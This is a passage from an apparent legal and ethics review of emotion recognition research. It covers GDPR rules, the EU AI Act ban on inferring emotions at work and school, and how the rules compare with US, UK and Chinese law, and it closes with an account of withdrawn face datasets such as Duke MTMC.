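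A host can also keep the recordings on its own computers, as the SHRP 2 driving study did with its face videos, but let outside researchers send in their programs instead of travelling there. The host checks the results before releasing them and can add differentially private noise to any averages. This arrangement is probably the best compromise between accuracy and protection for small collections of recognisable faces, but someone has to pay for the computers and staff for as long as the data exist.

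### Do the fixes protect the right thing?

Most of the technical fixes that Chowdhary and colleagues reviewed protect the recording, and only six of the 62 papers considered the nature of the emotion inferences. Twenty-one treated privacy as only a matter of data security, and thirteen treated it as an obstacle to collecting enough data.

The papers also differed on which data are sensitive. Eight classed speech as sensitive, while two presented it as the safer alternative to faces. Others described the way people walk as less sensitive than a facial image, although software can recognise people by their walk too.

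Tomashenko and colleagues, who build voice-disguise tools, preserve emotion deliberately because some legitimate services need it, such as call centres that use outside firms to analyse speech. They consider this generally compatible with European data protection law if nobody can link the emotion to an individual and it does not reveal sensitive health information. They also present voice disguise as only one of several complementary protections. Chowdhary and colleagues accept that technical methods can be part of a broader plan.

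The builders' argument is strong for a shared research dataset, because a label such as "angry" can hardly make a participant lose a job if nobody can identify them. It is weaker where an institution already knows whom it is recording. A call centre knows which employee took each call, so disguising the voice hides the employee from the outside firm but not from the employer who receives the results. Depression research raises a different problem for the argument, because health information is what the researchers are looking for.

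Some teams in the review limited what they inferred as well as what they recorded. One measured engagement for a whole classroom, without tracking individual students or teachers. Another left drivers' faces and voices out of its system and let drivers choose which other personal data it could use. Two teams altered recordings so that emotion recognition software would fail on them. Such changes would ruin an affect dataset, but they could suit a lecture video that a university wants to share for teaching.

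## What does data protection law ask of researchers who make these recordings?

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires researchers to have a legal basis for using people's data, collect only what they need, tell people what will happen to the data and protect it. If researchers put safeguards in place, they can keep data for longer and reuse it more freely than a business could. The GDPR does not always require consent, though ethics committees usually do.

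Suppose a Finnish university films the faces of 40 students during a mock exam, measures their pulse and sweat with a wristband, and labels each minute "calm" or "stressed". Under the GDPR, the university is the "controller", meaning the party that decides why and how to use the data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives the most detailed advice for such a study in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The EDPB adopted the draft in April 2026 and took comments until 25 June. The guidelines are not binding, but regulators are likely to follow them.

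### Are the recordings personal data?

Recordings of the students' faces are personal data because people can recognise the students. The pulse recordings are also personal data, even when labelled with codes, because the university keeps the list that links the codes to names.

The labels also count as personal data. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled in the *Nowak* case that an examiner's comments on an exam script are personal data about the candidate. The same reasoning covers an observer's note that a student looked stressed. In 2025 the Court added that an opinion is personal data about the person who expresses it. If K-EmoCon had been recorded in Europe, a student's rating of a debating partner as bored would therefore be personal data about both of them.

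### Are they special-category data?

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of certain sensitive data unless an exception applies. These "special categories" include data about health, ethnic origin and religion, and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely.

According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the special categories of personal data cover inferred sensitive facts as well as data from which they could be deduced. A pain score or a depression score is therefore health data. The label "stressed" is harder to classify. One stressful mock exam reveals little about a student's health, but months of such labels might suggest an anxiety disorder. A wristband used to measure stress might also pick up an irregular heartbeat that nobody was looking for.

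Taken literally, the EDPB's definition would cover almost any face video, since a face can suggest ethnic origin or illness. But the board's earlier guidelines on video cameras apply Article 9 only when someone uses the footage to deduce sensitive facts. The Finnish team would be safest treating its recordings as health data from the start, which would require an Article 9 exception as well as an ordinary legal basis.

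### Why a face video may not be biometric data

The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that come from "specific technical processing" of physical, physiological or behavioural traits and that allow or confirm someone's unique identification. An ordinary video does not meet this definition until software processes it. Article 9 covers biometric data only when someone uses them to identify a person uniquely.

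Software that detects stress from a lowered brow does not try to identify the person. The EDPB's video guidelines give the similar example of a shop whose cameras estimate customers' age and gender to choose advertisements. Article 9 does not apply if the system creates no templates that could single people out. By the same logic, a face video used only to infer emotion falls outside the biometric category, although it is still personal data.

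Other laws draw the line elsewhere.

| Law | What counts as biometric data | Face video used only to infer emotion |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR and its UK version | Processed data that allow or confirm unique identification; extra protection only if used for that purpose | Usually no extra protection |
| EU AI Act | The same kind of processed data, without the condition about identification | Counts once software processes the face |
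| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Scans of face or hand geometry, voiceprints, fingerprints and eye scans, but not photographs | Disputed |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law | Biometric information as a type of sensitive information | Probably counts if software extracts facial features |

The mismatch between the two EU definitions has caused confusion. The Future of Privacy Forum, a US-based think tank, explains in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that the European Commission applies each definition within its own law. But according to the AI Act's preamble, the Act's definition should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's. If regulators did so strictly, many emotion recognition systems would fall outside the Act because they cannot identify anyone. Kolman (2025), in *The regulation of emotion recognition systems in the EU*, a law thesis at the University of Vienna,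 regards the AI Act's broader definition as helpful because it keeps such systems covered.

Critics of the gap in the GDPR argue that emotion inferences can harm people whether or not anyone uses their faces to identify them. The distinction between inferring emotions and identifying people also depends on researchers' intentions, which can change. For example, a later researcher might try to identify people from FacePsy's facial points, and participants cannot know this in advance.

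The argument against treating all processed face video as special-category data is practical, because a university would then need an exception to run software that only keeps a lecturer in the frame. A wider biometric category would also not cover emotions that software infers from written text. Protecting the emotion inference itself, whatever data it came from, would address the harm more directly. Until lawmakers do that, the gap in protection matters most for states such as boredom or amusement, because pain and depression already count as health data.

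### Choosing a legal basis

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. For the Finnish study, the main candidates are the students' consent and a task in the public interest.

Consent is a risky legal basis where one side has power over the other. The EDPB gives pupils and unemployed people as examples and advises researchers who have any doubt to choose another basis. A summary by the EDPB (2026) adds employees. The same doubt arises when university students take part in a study run by their teacher. Patients can validly consent unless their condition severely affects their ability to decide, but a clinic may not make treatment depend on agreeing to unrelated research.

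Payment can undermine consent too. The board accepts compensation for lost earnings but is wary of sums that make up a significant part of someone's regular income. By that standard, the roughly $85 that KAIST students received for four weeks would probably be acceptable for most of them.

The public-interest basis requires a national or EU law that authorises the research. The EDPB lists several such laws, though it notes that it has not reviewed them. One is Finland's Data Protection Act, which also provides an Article 9 exception for research. A private laboratory that no such law covers can rely on its "legitimate interest" in research if this outweighs the participants' interests and rights. It would still need an Article 9 exception, such as explicit consent, for any health data.

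Relying on the public-interest basis does not allow the university to film students who refuse. The ethics committee will usually require their agreement to take part, and the board says that researchers who promise to ask for consent as a safeguard must respect the answer. The legal basis matters more when a student changes their mind afterwards. If it was consent, the team must stop using the data when the student withdraws, and must delete it unless another legal basis justifies keeping it. If it was public interest, the student can only object, and the team can sometimes refuse. Students who signed a consent form may not know they have only these weaker rights, so the form should explain which basis applies.

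### What researchers may do that others may not

The research exceptions apply only to genuine research. The EDPB looks for a systematic method, ethical standards, results that others can check, independent researchers, and work that aims to add to general knowledge and has the potential to do so. It says a retailer that studies its own customers to improve its marketing does not qualify. A university that counted raised heads only to manage its courses would probably fail for the same reasons.

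| Rule | What the research exception allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delete data when the purpose is complete | Longer storage for further research | The team must name at least an area of research and regularly review whether it still needs the data |
| Use data only for compatible purposes | The GDPR presumes that new research is compatible with the original purpose | The new research still needs a legal basis |
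| Erase data on request | Refusal, if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it | The team must judge each request separately |
| Stop when someone objects | Refusal, if the research is necessary for a public-interest task | The team must consider the person's situation, such as a rare disease that makes them recognisable |

Researchers can more easily use the exception for erasure in a small study, where each person's data matter more to the result. Most affect datasets are small, so their participants are more likely to have a request refused. However, the board sets a high threshold, and wanting to keep the dataset tidy would not meet it. A team that expects to refuse requests should warn participants beforehand.

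The presumption about compatible purposes is of limited help when the original recordings relied on consent. If students consented to research on exam stress, a team that wants to use the same videos to build a lie detector must get their consent again or find another legal basis.

Broad consent can cover future studies if the consent form specifies a research area. The EDPB accepts oncology or criminology, but rejects "scientific research" alone. "Emotion research" is somewhere between these in breadth, and a safer form would specify a narrower field, such as stress during study and work. The board also wants researchers to make up for the vagueness, for example with a web page that describes each new project or an independent body that reviews it. In its example of a hospital network, consent to collect new data lasts five years, after which the hospital asks again.

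In another of the board's examples, a public agency holds coded notes by teachers and nurses on pupils' behaviour and well-being. Approved researchers may analyse the notes remotely but cannot download them, and anyone who wants data on mental well-being also needs ethical approval. This is similar to school affect research, and a school that collects engagement labels could follow the same model.

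Public access, which the Emo-DVS team gave as its justification for using online videos, does not remove the need for a legal basis under the GDPR. If the videos reveal health information, public availability satisfies Article 9 only if the people in them deliberately made that information public, so a video uploaded by a friend would not count.

### When data stop being personal

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Regulators consider cost, time and available technology when judging which means of identification someone is reasonably likely to use. Researchers must use anonymous data if that is enough for their purpose, and otherwise pseudonymised data if possible. The EDPB warns them not to give participants the impression that coded data will be anonymous.

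People disagreed for years about whose means of identification mattered, and the Court of Justice addressed the question on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced the names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which had no access to the key, according to William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*. Some of the commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed with them.

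The Court held that pseudonymised data are personal data for a recipient only if that recipient could realistically identify the people, including by comparing the data with other information. But the Court judged the duty to inform people from the SRB's point of view at the time it collected the comments. Because the SRB could identify the commenters, it had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

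In the Finnish study, a file's legal status can therefore depend on who holds it. The coded sweat recordings are personal data for the university, but they might be anonymous for a laboratory abroad that has neither the key nor any named recordings. They would be personal data for the wristband's maker if it could match them to customer accounts. The face videos would remain personal data for almost anyone who held them.

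Under this ruling, researchers can share some signals with fewer formalities. Participants may lose protection, because a laboratory for which the data are anonymous has no duty under the GDPR to delete them when someone withdraws. The university can close this gap with a contract that forbids re-identification and requires deletion on request. The university must also name the laboratory, or at least the type of recipient, when it recruits the students.

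The ruling concerned written comments. Body signals are a harder case because a hospital or fitness app may hold a named recording that could be matched to them. The laboratory's legal position could also change as matching software improves.

The EDPB's July draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), accepts that the same data may be anonymous for one holder but not for another. The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) concludes that anonymity depends on who has the data and what they can realistically do with it. According to Joshi, Brookes and Young's *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (2026), organisations had interpreted the judgment differently and faced practical difficulties because of it. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026).

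### Changes under negotiation

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes as an attempt to cut compliance costs for business. The proposal would have changed the definition of personal data so that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person. It went further than the Court by adding that information does not become personal merely because a later recipient could identify the person. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS urged lawmakers to reject this change.

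The proposal would also add a definition of scientific research that explicitly allows commercial aims. That would help companies developing affect recognition claim the research exceptions, although they would still have to follow ethical standards and aim to contribute to general knowledge.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position would keep the existing definition of personal data and add wording on pseudonymisation. The Council still has to agree a final text with the European Parliament, so researchers must follow the current rules for now.

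The Council's position would also make it easier to train AI on personal data. The campaign group noyb calls this "digital expropriation", and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects controversy. For affect recognition, this change could matter more than the definition, because it might let a company train an emotion model on recordings it collected for customer service without first asking the people in them.

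### Budapest Bank and the emotions of its staff

The Hungarian data protection authority dealt with a case like this in February 2022. Budapest Bank had recorded its customer service calls and used software to find keywords in the recordings and estimate the speakers' emotions. The software ranked the calls so that staff could phone dissatisfied customers back, and the bank used the results to assess the employees who took the calls. The bank told callers that it recorded them, but not that software would analyse their emotions.

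The bank claimed a legitimate interest in keeping its customers and working efficiently, rather than relying on consent. The authority found that the bank had not properly weighed this interest against people's rights, and that customers who did not know about the analysis could not object to it.

The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the authority stressed that employees were vulnerable because of their subordinate position, so the bank could not assume that its reasons for analysing customers also justified analysing staff. The authority fined the bank 250 million forints, about €700,000 at the time, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions.

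The authority did not treat the voice data as biometric data under Article 9, but the bank still lost under the rules for ordinary personal data. This weakens the claim that emotion inferences are unprotected unless they legally count as biometric data. However, the bank lost partly because of its secrecy. A company that informed everyone and made a serious assessment would have been harder to stop under the GDPR alone. The decision implies that researchers who want to use workplace recordings need to assess the risks to employees separately, including the risk that the employer sees the results.

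### The United States

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Its main rule for research is the Common Rule, which some universities also apply to studies without federal support.

The Common Rule protects information only if the researcher can readily work out whose it is. A laboratory that receives coded pulse recordings and agrees never to obtain the key usually does not need a new ethics review. American researchers have therefore long worked with an idea similar to the one the EU Court accepted in 2025.

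Some affect studies are exempt from most of the rule. The exemption covers brief, harmless experiments in which adults agree beforehand to take part and researchers collect only their answers or an audiovisual recording. Filming adults' faces while they watch funny clips could qualify, but the exemption does not mention body sensors, so adding a wristband could mean a fuller review. This makes little sense as privacy protection, because people are easier to identify from their faces than from their pulses.

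Under the rule, ethics committees also should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A committee can ask whether a stress dataset might leak, but the rule discourages it from rejecting the study because employers might later use the resulting software.

State biometric laws apply mainly to businesses. The strictest is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires a written release and a public schedule for deleting the data. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The Act excludes government bodies, such as state universities, and information captured from patients in health care. Federal judges have also dismissed claims against private universities because handling student loans makes them financial institutions, which are also exempt. These exemptions don't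 cover a company that recruits volunteers in Chicago.

Courts disagree about whether the Illinois law covers face scans that do not identify anyone. In 2024 a federal appeals court in California ruled for Meta because its face measurements could not identify people. The same year, a federal judge in Illinois let job applicants proceed with a claim against HireVue, whose software had analysed their faces in video interviews. A company that maps faces only to infer emotion should therefore obtain a written release.

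Several states have also begun to protect neural data, but their laws differ in scope. California's covers measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, which clearly include EEG and might include skin conductance, because nerves control the sweat glands. Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system. Colorado's treats neural data as sensitive only if someone uses them, or intends to use them, to identify people, so an EEG headset that only infers mood could fall outside the law. All three laws mainly regulate companies, and most university studies are exempt.

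### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and amended it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, people can validly consent to an "area of scientific research" if researchers could not fully identify their purposes when they collected the data. The researchers must also follow recognised ethical standards and, where the research allows, let people consent to only part of it.

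The EU version has similar wording, but in its preamble, which guides interpretation and is not directly binding. The UK put the idea into the law itself, so researchers there can be more certain that broad consent is valid, and participants have a firmer claim to separate choices like those K-EmoCon offered. The UK law still does not define how wide an area of research may be.

The Act also defines scientific research as any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether commercial or not, which is a looser test than the EDPB's six factors. But the UK's research exceptions don't cover studies that lead to decisions about particular people, unless they are approved medical research. A team that passed its "disengaged" labels to a student's tutor could lose those exceptions.

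### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats biometric and health information as sensitive, along with all personal information about children under 14. To use sensitive information, organisations need a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and "separate consent", which is agreement to that particular use, not bundled with other terms. The law has no general research basis like the one in Finland. Coded data remain personal information if someone could identify the person with further information. Sending personal information abroad also generally requires separate consent.

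Under rules that took effect in June 2025, organisations may not use face recognition as the only way to verify people's identity if other methods exist, according to the 全国教育辟谣平台. A university that uses it for attendance must therefore offer an alternative, such as a student card.

China's face recognition rules define face recognition as a technology for identifying individuals, so software that only estimates emotion may fall outside them. They also exempt research and development and the training of algorithms. A Chinese team that collects faces for an emotion dataset still needs separate consent under the general data protection law, but it may not have to follow the more detailed safeguards in these rules.

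### Lawful in one place, unlawful in another

Differences between these laws can change whether the same dataset is legal.

| Dataset | Where it could be lawful | Where it would be unlawful or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| An employer labels emotions in staff phone calls after every employee signs a form | Most US states | The EU, where employees can rarely give free consent |
| A company maps volunteers' faces to infer mood, with a clear notice but no written release | Possibly the EU, as ordinary personal data under a legitimate interest | Illinois |
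| A university films students under a research law, with one signature for taking part and sharing the video | Finland, if the university meets the law's safeguards | China, without separate consent |
| A laboratory posts unnamed heart recordings online after participants agree to "future research" | The United States, if researchers cannot readily identify anyone | The EU, where the purpose is too vague and some downloaders may hold named recordings |

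A dataset made lawfully in one country is not automatically lawful to use in another. If a German laboratory obtains face videos from South Korea, it is responsible under the GDPR for its own use of them. It needs a legal basis, and an Article 9 exception if it infers pain or depression. It must also inform the participants. If that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, it should publish the information instead.

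The laboratory can do this only if it knows what the participants agreed to. Teams that expect international users should therefore publish a blank copy of the consent form with the dataset and record which uses each participant accepted.

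## Does the EU ban on emotion recognition at school and work reach research?

Researchers in the EU can record students or workers, and train a model on the recordings, without breaking the ban. The ban stops schools and employers from using the model on them, and it probably stops researchers from trying the model out in a real lesson. Students and employees cannot make a forbidden use legal by consenting to it.

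### What Article 5(1)(f) forbids

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act contained no such ban. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, data protection authorities and civil society groups asked for one, and the European Parliament included it in its 2023 amendments.

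The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*.

A practice is illegal under this point only if it meets four conditions. Most of the examples in the table come from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

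| Condition | Example that meets it | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system | A school runs engagement software | A laboratory trains a model and keeps it |
| The system infers emotions from biometric data | Software detects anger from a voice or a way of typing | A broadcaster counts how often its newsreaders smile |
| This happens at work or in education | A school requires pupils to use a language app that infers emotions | An adult uses the same app independently |
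| No medical or safety reason applies | An employer tracks job satisfaction | An autistic student uses software to understand classmates' emotions |

The Commission reads the ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data, so inferring them from written text is allowed. That condition comes from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system and does not appear in the ban. A European university that copied the Ecuadorian system for analysing students' faces, voices and forum posts would have to switch off the face and voice analysis but could keep labelling posts "anxiety". Data protection law would still apply to those labels.

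The Commission counts interest and attention as emotions when a school infers them. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, likewise lists software that monitors students' attention as an example of a banned practice. Nanjing University's "heads-up rate" would be a borderline case in the EU. The Act does not treat merely detecting a movement, such as a raised head, as emotion recognition, but the university would break the ban if it used head position to infer that a particular student was bored.

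The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025 and formally adopted the guidelines in July, once they had been translated into the EU's official languages. According to BioDiritto, a biolaw site at the University of Trento, the July version still treats the exceptions as narrow, generally does not extend them to monitoring stress or boredom, and leaves some research before a product's release outside the Act.

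### Weak science or unequal power?

In the Act's preamble, lawmakers gave two reasons for the ban. One was "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition, which they described as unreliable, unspecific and hard to generalise. Barrett and her co-authors had made the same three criticisms, and a fourth, in 2019. The other was the imbalance of power between institutions and the people who work or study in them.

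Some commentators worry that the ban would lose its basis if better technology overcame the scientific objection. Kupiec, in *Teaching without emotions*, disagrees and argues that power is the main reason for the ban. Even a perfectly accurate system would let a school base decisions on feelings that students had not chosen to reveal, and students would find this surveillance hard to notice or contest.

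The scope of the ban supports Kupiec. Emotion recognition is no more reliable on shoppers than on cashiers, but the ban protects only the cashiers. The Commission says the ban is limited to work and education because of the imbalance of power there. But lawmakers also cited the science, so a government that wanted to relax the ban could point to any study in which the technology performed well.

### Exceptions for medicine and safety

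The Commission reads both exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a medical device with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU rules. Software for detecting burnout or depression among staff or students does not qualify, and neither does general stress monitoring. A university therefore could not scan lecture videos for students who seem depressed, even to offer them help.

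Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not qualify. An employer may measure anxiety or boredom only if stress or lost concentration would create a specific danger, such as when someone operates dangerous machinery. The employer must also check whether something less intrusive would work, limit how long and how widely it monitors people, and never use the data to judge their performance.

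The ban does not cover a doctor who uses emotion recognition to examine a patient, although the clinic is the doctor's workplace. The system may also pick up the emotions of nurses who walk past. The Commission accepts that this is sometimes unavoidable, provided that the system is not aimed at staff and does not adversely affect them.

Kupiec argues that even when an exception applies, an institution would struggle to meet the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, because nobody can verify an inner feeling. This is a serious objection to recording "frustrated" as a fact about a student, but a weaker one if the result is recorded as an estimate, along with how often such estimates are wrong.

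### Why pain and fatigue are not emotions

The Act's preamble classes pain and fatigue as physical states rather than emotions. Its example is software that detects tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents, which suggests that lawmakers wanted to protect such safety systems. The pain detector built from the shoulder videos is therefore not an emotion recognition system under the Act.

Scientists do not sharply separate pain from emotion. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience". A lowered brow adds to the shoulder pain score, but it is also part of the scowl that researchers associate with anger. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that expressions of pain or fatigue can be mistaken for emotions. The Commission says that nobody may avoid the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude", but it gives no similar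 warning about calling an emotion fatigue.

The Act does not settle whether stress is an emotion or a physical state. Wolters Kluwer infers that the Commission sees it as an emotion, because the guidelines discuss stress monitoring under the exceptions to the ban, and it would need no exception if the ban did not cover it. If that reading is right, an employer could not monitor its office staff with a wristband model trained on the stress dataset WESAD.

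### What counts as excluded research

Two provisions exclude research from the Act. Article 2(6) covers AI systems and models that are developed and put into service solely for scientific research, along with their outputs. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before anyone sells a system or puts it into service. A start-up can rely on Article 2(8) while it builds an emotion detector, but not once it supplies the product to a customer.

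Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, that is, temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The Commission gives the example of a town that recruits volunteers to test face recognition in its streets during carnival. Although the volunteers have agreed, the town must either follow the Act's rules in full or use one of the Act's special testing schemes.

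Article 60 sets out one such scheme, for high-risk systems. The developer needs approval from a national authority and informed consent from the participants. Testing can normally last no more than six months, and can be extended once by another six. Participants can withdraw without giving a reason and ask for their personal data to be deleted. But Article 60 does not override the bans in Article 5, so a developer cannot test a prohibited system even if participants consent.

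Data protection law still applies to research excluded from the AI Act, and the Commission expects researchers to follow recognised ethical standards. An ethics committee can therefore refuse a study that the Act does not cover.

### Filming a class for a model that nobody deploys

The AI Act allows a Dutch university, for example, to film 25 pupils in maths lessons, pay people to label each minute "engaged" or "bored", and train a model that no school will ever use. The filming involves no AI, people supply the labels, and the training is research. The team can also run the model on the stored videos to see how often it agrees with the labels. The team still needs a legal basis under the GDPR, permission from parents, and a fair arrangement for pupils who refuse.

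The ban was already in force when the Madrid team recorded its students' presentations in spring 2025, and a research assistant labelled speakers "stressed" by hand.

The university should not give the school a list of pupils whom the model has labelled as bored. The model would then no longer serve only research, and the school would be acting on inferences about its own pupils' emotions, even though the software never ran in the classroom.

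It is less clear whether the university may publish the trained model. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, supplying a system free of charge can count as placing it on the market, but only in the course of a commercial activity. A university can therefore probably share a model with other researchers, but a company that releases one to attract customers may be breaking the ban. An open-source licence would not help, because the Act's exclusion for open-source software does not cover banned practices. Whoever publishes the model should at least forbid its use on students and employees, as the Commission suggests for general-purpose systems that can infer emotions.

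### Trying the model in a live lesson

If the team instead runs the model during lessons and shows the teacher a score for each pupil, it breaks the ban, even if every parent signs a consent form. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover real-world testing.

Showing only a class average might not exempt a system from the ban. The Commission accepts systems that measure the general mood of a crowd without inferring anyone's emotions, but software that scores each face and then averages the scores infers the emotions of individual pupils.

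The hardest case is a silent trial, in which the model runs during the lesson but only the researchers see the scores. They compare the scores with what pupils say they felt, then delete the scores. The team could argue that the system is exempt under Article 2(6) because it serves only research, since the Commission mentions the limit on real-world testing only in connection with Article 2(8). But this reading would let universities avoid the Act's testing rules whenever they described a trial as science.

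The team can avoid the question by recording the lesson and running the model afterwards in the laboratory. It would measure accuracy just as well, but it would not learn how teachers respond to live scores. It could study that in a simulated lesson with adult volunteers.

### Recording lorry drivers for fatigue

Suppose a research institute films lorry drivers on night shifts to train a drowsiness detector. The cab is a workplace, but fatigue is not an emotion under the Act, so the ban doesn't apply. The institute can test the detector on the road, and a haulage company can later use it to warn drivers. If the company also uses the results to evaluate drivers, the system may count as high-risk under the Act's rules on managing workers.

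The same videos could also train a model to detect anger. The institute may do this as research, but the haulage company could use the model only for safety reasons. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the safety exception might cover systems that measure workers' emotional state in transport. The company would have to show why a less intrusive measure, such as a warning to look at the road, would not be enough. That would be difficult if emotion accounts for far fewer crashes than distraction, as the SHRP 2 figures imply.

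The Commission forbids schools to infer attention, while another EU law requires new lorries to warn distracted drivers. The two rules can be reconciled if the lorry only checks where the driver is looking. The Commission similarly allows universities to track students' gaze during online exams to detect cheating, but not to infer anxiety from it. A system that inferred boredom in a driver would be inferring an emotion, so its owner would need a safety reason to use it.

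### What lawyers still dispute

The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban seems to leave out intentions, such as an employee's plan to resign. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority interpret the ban as covering intentions too. Kupiec would also apply it to exam software that uses eye movements to judge whether a student intends to cheat, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view of gaze tracking.

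The forum also asks whether the ban covers software with another main purpose, such as a program that transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. The Act does not distinguish mood from emotion, which matters to researchers who study depression. The Commission has said that detecting depression at work or in education remains prohibited, which suggests that the ban covers longer-lasting states. The AI Act and the GDPR also define biometric data differently, which adds to the doubt.

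A system that falls outside the ban may still be unlawful under other laws such as the GDPR, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### Emotion recognition elsewhere, and the new dates

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal in the EU but counts as high-risk. Its developers will have to manage risks, govern their training data and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The proposed changes to the GDPR are separate and still under negotiation.

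| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education |
| 2 August 2025 | Penalties for breaking the ban |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is being used on them |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for emotion recognition elsewhere |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

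The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) links the delay partly to missing technical standards, only one of which had appeared by October 2026. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so companies will have to comply even if the remaining standards are late. The delay did not affect the ban.

The high-risk rules will also affect researchers who share recordings. Companies that train high-risk systems will have to check where their data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. A dataset without a record of what participants agreed to will therefore be harder to use in a product. Many wearables may be affected, since the Commission's draft guidelines class smartwatches that detect feelings from heart rate as high-risk, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*.

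### Is the research exclusion a loophole?

The research exclusion is arguably a loophole, because the reason for the ban applies to research too. If students need protection because their university has power over them, they need it just as much when the university films them for a dataset. The exclusion also depends on what researchers intend at the time, but the recordings can outlast the project. A company could train a model on videos from a European classroom, and the ban would not stop it from selling that model to shops in the EU or schools in China.

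A separate ban on indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet does little to close this gap because it covers databases for face recognition. The European Commission says the ban does not apply to images used only to train or test AI without identifying people. Teams can therefore still gather online videos for emotion datasets under the AI Act, though they need a legal basis under the GDPR.

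Defenders of the exclusion reply that nobody can check whether emotion recognition works unless they record people. Independent researchers need recordings to test companies' claims and to find out which groups a system misjudges. The EU's data protection authorities wanted a much wider ban in 2021, but they asked for an exception for research. If research were banned too, most of the evidence would come from companies that sell these systems elsewhere.

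The defenders are right that the exclusion is needed, but their argument supports only some of the research it permits. Checking a company's claims takes a sample of recordings and a laboratory, not a large collection of classroom videos that companies can reuse for other products. The GDPR already helps ethics committees and regulators distinguish between these uses, because researchers must show that they need the data for their stated purpose. A team that wants to film pupils for a product that no EU school may use should have to explain why it can't film adult volunteers instead.

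## What does dataset ethics guidance ask, and do new datasets follow it?

Under dataset ethics guidance, researchers should get consent from everyone they record, take extra care with people who cannot easily refuse, and let participants withdraw later. Most of this guidance is voluntary. New affect datasets follow parts of it, but one published in 2026 shows people who were not asked for consent.

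### Withdrawn face datasets

In 2014 researchers at Duke University used eight campus cameras to film about 2,000 people, mostly students. *Duke MTMC Dataset* (Harvey, 2021) reports that they timed the recording to catch students walking between lectures. They wanted to improve software that follows a person from one camera to the next, and they let anyone download the footage.

The team had put up posters at every entrance to the area, with contact details for people who wanted their data erased. Nobody got in touch, but people on their way to a lecture rarely stop to read posters. The Duke Chronicle's *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019) is a letter of apology from the researcher responsible, who admits departing from the ethics committee's guidance by filming outdoors and releasing the data without protections. The researcher also says they never worked on face recognition, but others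 used the footage for it. Harvey traced the dataset to the Chinese surveillance companies SenseTime and Hikvision, a Chinese military university and the US Department of Homeland Security.

Another campus dataset besides Duke's, the *UnConstrained College Students Dataset*, contains long-range photographs of more than 1,700 students and passers-by at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs.

Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M dataset, published in 2016, held about 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people, taken from the web. Many came from sites such as Flickr, where photographers had posted them under Creative Commons licences that let others reuse them (Fortune, 2019). Nobody asked the people in the pictures for their consent, according to Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down*.

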